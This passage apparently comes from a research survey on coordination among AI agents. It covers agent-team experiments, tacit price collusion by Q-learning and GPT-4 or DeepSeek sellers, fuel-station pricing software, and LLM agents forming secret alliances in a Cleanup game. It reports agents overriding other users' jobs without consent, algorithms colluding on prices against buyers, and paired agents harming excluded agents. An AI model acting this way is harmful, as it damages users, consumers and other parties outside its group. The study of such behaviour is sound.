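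The causes differed between settings. In the computing task, many agents never acted, and the share of Sonnet agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent as teams grew from four to sixteen. In the shared orders, messages often arrived too late. The agent placing the order had been sent the relevant request in at least 94 per cent of cases, but had it in context when ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent. In the clinic, Opus agents did better without direct messages (81.0 per cent, against 69.5 with them), although they could still read shared patient notes.

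The remedies differed because the causes did. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent told to rank jobs by value, and teams of four and eight then beat the coordinator. For the shared orders, 73 per cent of previously failed Opus episodes succeeded when an agent couldn't check out until it had read its messages. But 46 per cent succeeded when they were rerun without this change, so much of the apparent improvement was due to chance. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the Opus team to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3. Only the team received these instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that separate agents are better than a coordinator given the same instructions.

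A group could score higher even when its agents treated each other's users badly. In the computing task, agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode. Episodes in which this happened usually scored higher than others from the same scenario.

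## Coordination that pays the agents and costs others

The joint return adds up only the agents' returns. If the agents are sellers, it leaves out their customers' losses, so two sellers that learn to keep prices high can look like a successful team. Whether their coordination counts as a good result depends on whose returns the researcher includes.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market. Each seller pays 1 for every unit it supplies, and buyers choose one of the two products or neither. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the share of buyers who choose the first product is

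q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

and the first seller's profit per potential buyer is (p₁ − 1) · q₁. Two prices serve as benchmarks. At the competitive price, 1.47, neither seller could gain by changing its own price if the game lasted a single round. At the monopoly price, 1.93, the joint profit is as high as possible. The table follows from the demand formula. Buyers' surplus is what their purchases are worth to them beyond what they pay.

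| Price charged by both sellers | Sellers' joint profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 0.446 | 0.715 | 1.161 |
| 1.78 | 0.646 | 0.440 | 1.086 |
| 1.93 (monopoly) | 0.675 | 0.327 | 1.002 |

If both prices rise from 1.47 to 1.78, the sellers together gain 0.200 and the buyers lose 0.275. Sellers that reach 1.78 by responding to each other are collaborating if the group includes only the sellers, but the same behaviour leaves the group worse off by 0.075 if it also includes the buyers.

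### How the sellers learn and what they earn

The sellers are independent learners, each with its own Q-learning table. They choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. Each seller observes both prices from the previous period, chooses a price, and then receives its own profit. It isn't given the demand formula and can't send messages. There are 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs of previous prices, so each table holds 225 × 15 = 3,375 estimates.

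At the main setting, a seller picks a random price with probability e^(−0.000004t) in period t, so all its choices are random at first and 14 per cent are still random after 500,000 periods. A session ends when neither seller's preferred price has changed in any state for 100,000 periods. Sessions lasted 850,000 periods on average in the middle of the range of settings that Calvano and colleagues tried.

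To measure the result, they calculate the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Suppose each seller would earn 20 at the competitive price and 30 at the monopoly price. If they earn 28 and 29, the average is 28.5 and the profit gain is (28.5 − 20)/(30 − 20) = 0.85. Profits of 37 and 20 would also give 0.85, so the profit gain, like the joint return, doesn't show how the agents divide the total.

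In 1,000 sessions at the main setting, the average profit gain was 85 per cent. It stayed between 70 and 90 per cent across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration. Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, rewrote the program in another language and found the same range. Changes to the market mattered more:

| Change from the main setting | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
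| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's unit cost is 0.25 instead of 1 | 71% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |
| Discount factor of 0.35 | 16% |

The last figure is close to competitive pricing. The exact competitive price is not among the 15 options, and sellers that settled on the nearest option above it would already have a profit gain of about 12 per cent.

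### The forced price-cut test

High prices alone don't show why neither seller undercuts the other. Many economists call high prices collusion only if sellers sustain them by rewarding restraint and punishing price cuts. Others use the word whenever learning algorithms reach prices above the competitive level, as *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) does.

To look for punishment, Calvano and colleagues intervened after training:

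1. Start from the prices on which the two sellers have settled.
2. For one period, force one seller to charge the price that would earn it the most against the other's current price.
3. Let both sellers follow their learned policies again, and record their prices.
4. Compare the first seller's discounted profit with what it would have earned without the cut.

When one seller was forced to cut its price, the other cut its own in the next period. Both prices then returned to their earlier levels, usually within five to seven periods. A seller that had been charging 1.78 typically cut its price to about 1.54. The forced cut lowered the first seller's discounted profit in more than 95 per cent of cases.

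The experimenters set one seller's price and watched the other's, so the test is good evidence that one seller's price influences the other's. Calvano and colleagues interpret the response as learned punishment, because after a small forced cut, both sellers moved to prices even lower than the forced one. A system that was simply returning to its stable prices would not be expected to do this.

### Punishment or a failure to explore

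The rival explanation is that the sellers never learn that undercutting would be profitable. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found high prices even among algorithms with no memory of past prices and among algorithms that optimized only for current profit, neither of which can be deterred by later punishment.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) replied in *Algorithmic collusion* with experiments on how the algorithms explore. The two sellers now offered identical products at a unit cost of 1, and buyers would pay up to 2. One group of algorithms tried prices at random, as in the 2020 study. The other started with estimates of what each price would earn, all set far too high. Trying a price lowers its estimate relative to those of untried prices, so the algorithm works through its options without choosing at random. It stops exploring once its estimates match what it earns.

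| Sellers | Random exploration | Estimates that start too high |
|---|---|---|
| No memory of past prices | About 1.07, the lowest price above cost | Well above cost |
| Memory, but almost no weight on future profit | Competitive | High |
| Memory and enough weight on future profit | More than 80% of monopoly profit | High |

Sellers that explored at random kept prices high only where punishment could work in principle, and in the forced price-cut test they lowered their prices in response. Sellers with inflated estimates did not lower their prices in response when they had no memory or put almost no weight on the future. Calvano and colleagues therefore accept that a failure to explore can produce high prices, but they attribute that failure to one way of exploring and maintain that their original sellers learned to punish.

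Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, challenge that conclusion. They trained 1,024 pairs in the market of the 2020 study, switched learning off and repeated the price-cut test. The pattern was there. The cut brought the first seller an extra profit of 0.035 on average and cost it 0.208 in later periods, and it was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. Further tests, however, fitted poorly with a learned rule for punishing cuts:

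- Forcing one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level made the other cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, from about 1.78 to 1.51. Epivent and Lambin had reported this reaction earlier.
- In 914 pairs, every one of the 225 possible states led back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices. The return after a forced cut would therefore have followed any other disturbance too.
- The researchers paired each seller with a scripted one that kept its price high until undercut and then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the trained sellers had undercut it.
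- They also calculated the most profitable policy against each trained seller, allowing for that seller's reactions. It earned 17.5 per cent more on average than the policy its partner had learned.

The objection that the algorithms also react to price increases is the weaker one. As Calvano and colleagues noted in their 2023 reply, standard punishment strategies in game theory also respond to any departure from the agreed price, up or down. They still found it puzzling that algorithms would learn this by trial and error. The two teams also agree that pairs return to their earlier prices from almost any starting point, which the 2020 study had found in 92 per cent of sessions, but they interpret this differently.

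The dip below a small forced price cut could also occur without either seller having learned to punish or deter cuts. Any unusual pair of prices takes the sellers to a part of their tables that they seldom visited late in training. According to the 2020 study, the prices stored there are fairly competitive on average, so even a small cut could lead to much lower prices.

The possible improvement of 17.5 per cent is the strongest evidence against deterrence, but it is hard to reconcile with the original results. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half the sessions at their main setting, each seller's policy was a best reply to the other's at the prices they reached. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found only one such pair among 1,024. They believe that the earlier check covered only single price changes, whereas theirs covered every possible plan. Yet the 2020 paper describes its check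 as a comparison with the best response to the rival's final strategy, which should include longer plans. Differences in training explain part of the gap. When five pairs were trained until their policies were stable, as in the original, the possible improvement fell to 10.4 per cent, though five pairs are too few to settle the question.

Pairing sellers from different sessions, a form of cross-play, sharply reduces their profits and prices. In the 2020 study, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, but the sellers were still learning and recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept learning off and measured prices instead of profits. On a scale from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price, the average fell from 0.67 to 0.13. (The 0.67 is comparable to the 2020 study's 85 per cent, because two sellers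 that both charge 1.775 score 0.67 on the price scale and have a profit gain of about 87 per cent.) Prices fell just as far when the new partners had previously charged the same price. Prices therefore stay high because of a convention within each pair, much like the conventions in Hanabi.

### When each explanation may hold

Recent work suggests that Q-learning sellers can either miss a profitable undercut or learn to punish deviations. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives the probability of the first outcome and proves that the sellers' initial estimates alone can determine which one occurs. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), a Q-learning seller converged to a simple rule that rewards mutual cooperation and punishes a deviation for exactly one period.

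Conjeaud (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, studied firms that choose how much their Q-learning algorithms explore. Each firm may have a reason to explore more, since it would earn more if it found a profitable way to undercut its rival. In every equilibrium, both firms still earned more than at the competitive outcome. In simulations, they tended to choose more exploration than was best for their joint profit, so competition over exploration reduced their gain but did not remove it.

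A different learning algorithm can remove this effect. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested all 28 pairings of seven standard learning algorithms, including PPO, in a market where the cheaper seller gets every buyer. After 10 million periods, 25 of the 28 markets had competitive prices. The main exception was UCB, an algorithm that favours options whose value is still uncertain. Two UCB sellers kept prices near the maximum. The seven algorithms did not include Q-learning, but *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* finds no evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. The 85 per cent figure therefore shows that independent learners can keep prices high, but it is a poor guide to how often they do.

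### Pricing by language models

Q-learning needs hundreds of thousands of periods, which would take years in most shops. Language models need far fewer because they already have general knowledge, including knowledge of markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents with no training for the task into the market of the 2020 study for 300 periods. In each period, an agent received the prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention coordination.

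The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. One repeated that profit was the goal, and the other added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, but they were clearly higher with the first, which also brought profits close to the monopoly level. The main results also held with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

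Agents with the first version wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether this affects prices, Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes in early periods of finished runs with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Over 3,024 trials, this raised the price by 0.039 on average, less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. On their own, the agents mentioned price wars in only 239 of 88,419 sentences.

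In a real market, sellers would probably use different models with different instructions. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied these conditions in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, with agents based on DeepSeek-R1. They instructed patient agents to maximise profit over a long horizon and short-sighted agents to maximise it over a short one.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
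|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning seller that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning seller with a fixed policy | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

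Most differences between sellers lowered prices, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Adding a third seller raised prices, though the agents took longer to settle.

Prices also depend on how a firm connects the model to the market. Bichler and colleagues found that agents that saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, and set one price per period kept prices high even where the cheaper seller gets every buyer. Agents that saw only summaries and issued a set of price probabilities every 25 periods moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. The two designs differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible.

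### Evidence from fuel stations

Field evidence comes mainly from Germany, where pricing software for fuel stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no record of which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software spread. Stations that adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, so the researchers used decisions at brand headquarters to help isolate the software's effect.

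In their 2020 working paper, Assad and co-authors report that adopting the software raised margins by 9 per cent, but only at stations with a local competitor. In markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change if one adopted it and rose by 28 per cent if both did. If the software raised margins simply by estimating demand better, stations without a competitor should have gained too. The pattern fits softer competition between algorithms, and Clark and Ershov, two of the co-authors, conclude that adoption may have softened competition.

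The study can't show how the software kept margins up. Nobody outside the firms knows which algorithms the stations used, whether those algorithms learned from their own profits or how they would have responded to a forced price cut. The high margins could come from punishment of price cuts, from a failure to undercut or from rules a programmer wrote, and buyers would lose the same amount in each case.

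### A secret alliance in Cleanup

Coordination can also harm other agents in the same game. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested this in a text version of Cleanup with four agents. The agents ran on four small language models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and followed prompts without any training for the game. The researchers ran each sequence of 20 games, with 30 steps per game, on three random seeds.

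In one condition, two of the four agents could gain a private message channel from game 5 onward. In another, two could gain a private strategic hint from game 10 onward. The pair received the tool only if both agreed, and the other two agents didn't know about it. The equality measure described earlier, applied to the agents' total scores, ended at 0.94 without a tool, 0.67 with the channel and 0.79 with the hint.

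Most of this fall seems to come from harm to the excluded agents. Their total scores almost stopped growing once the pair had the tool, while the pair kept earning. The excluded agents also nearly stopped cleaning the river and using the beam that freezes others.

The pair need not have gained anything to produce the measured equality. Suppose every agent earns 1 per game until the tool arrives, after which the pair still earns 1 each and the others earn nothing. The group's joint return then falls from 4 to 2 per game. If the tool arrives after 5 games, the final totals are 20, 20, 5 and 5, and equality is 0.70. If it arrives after 10 games, the totals are 20, 20, 10 and 10, and equality is 0.83. Both values are close to the measured ones, so the channel may look worse than the hint partly because the pair had it for longer.
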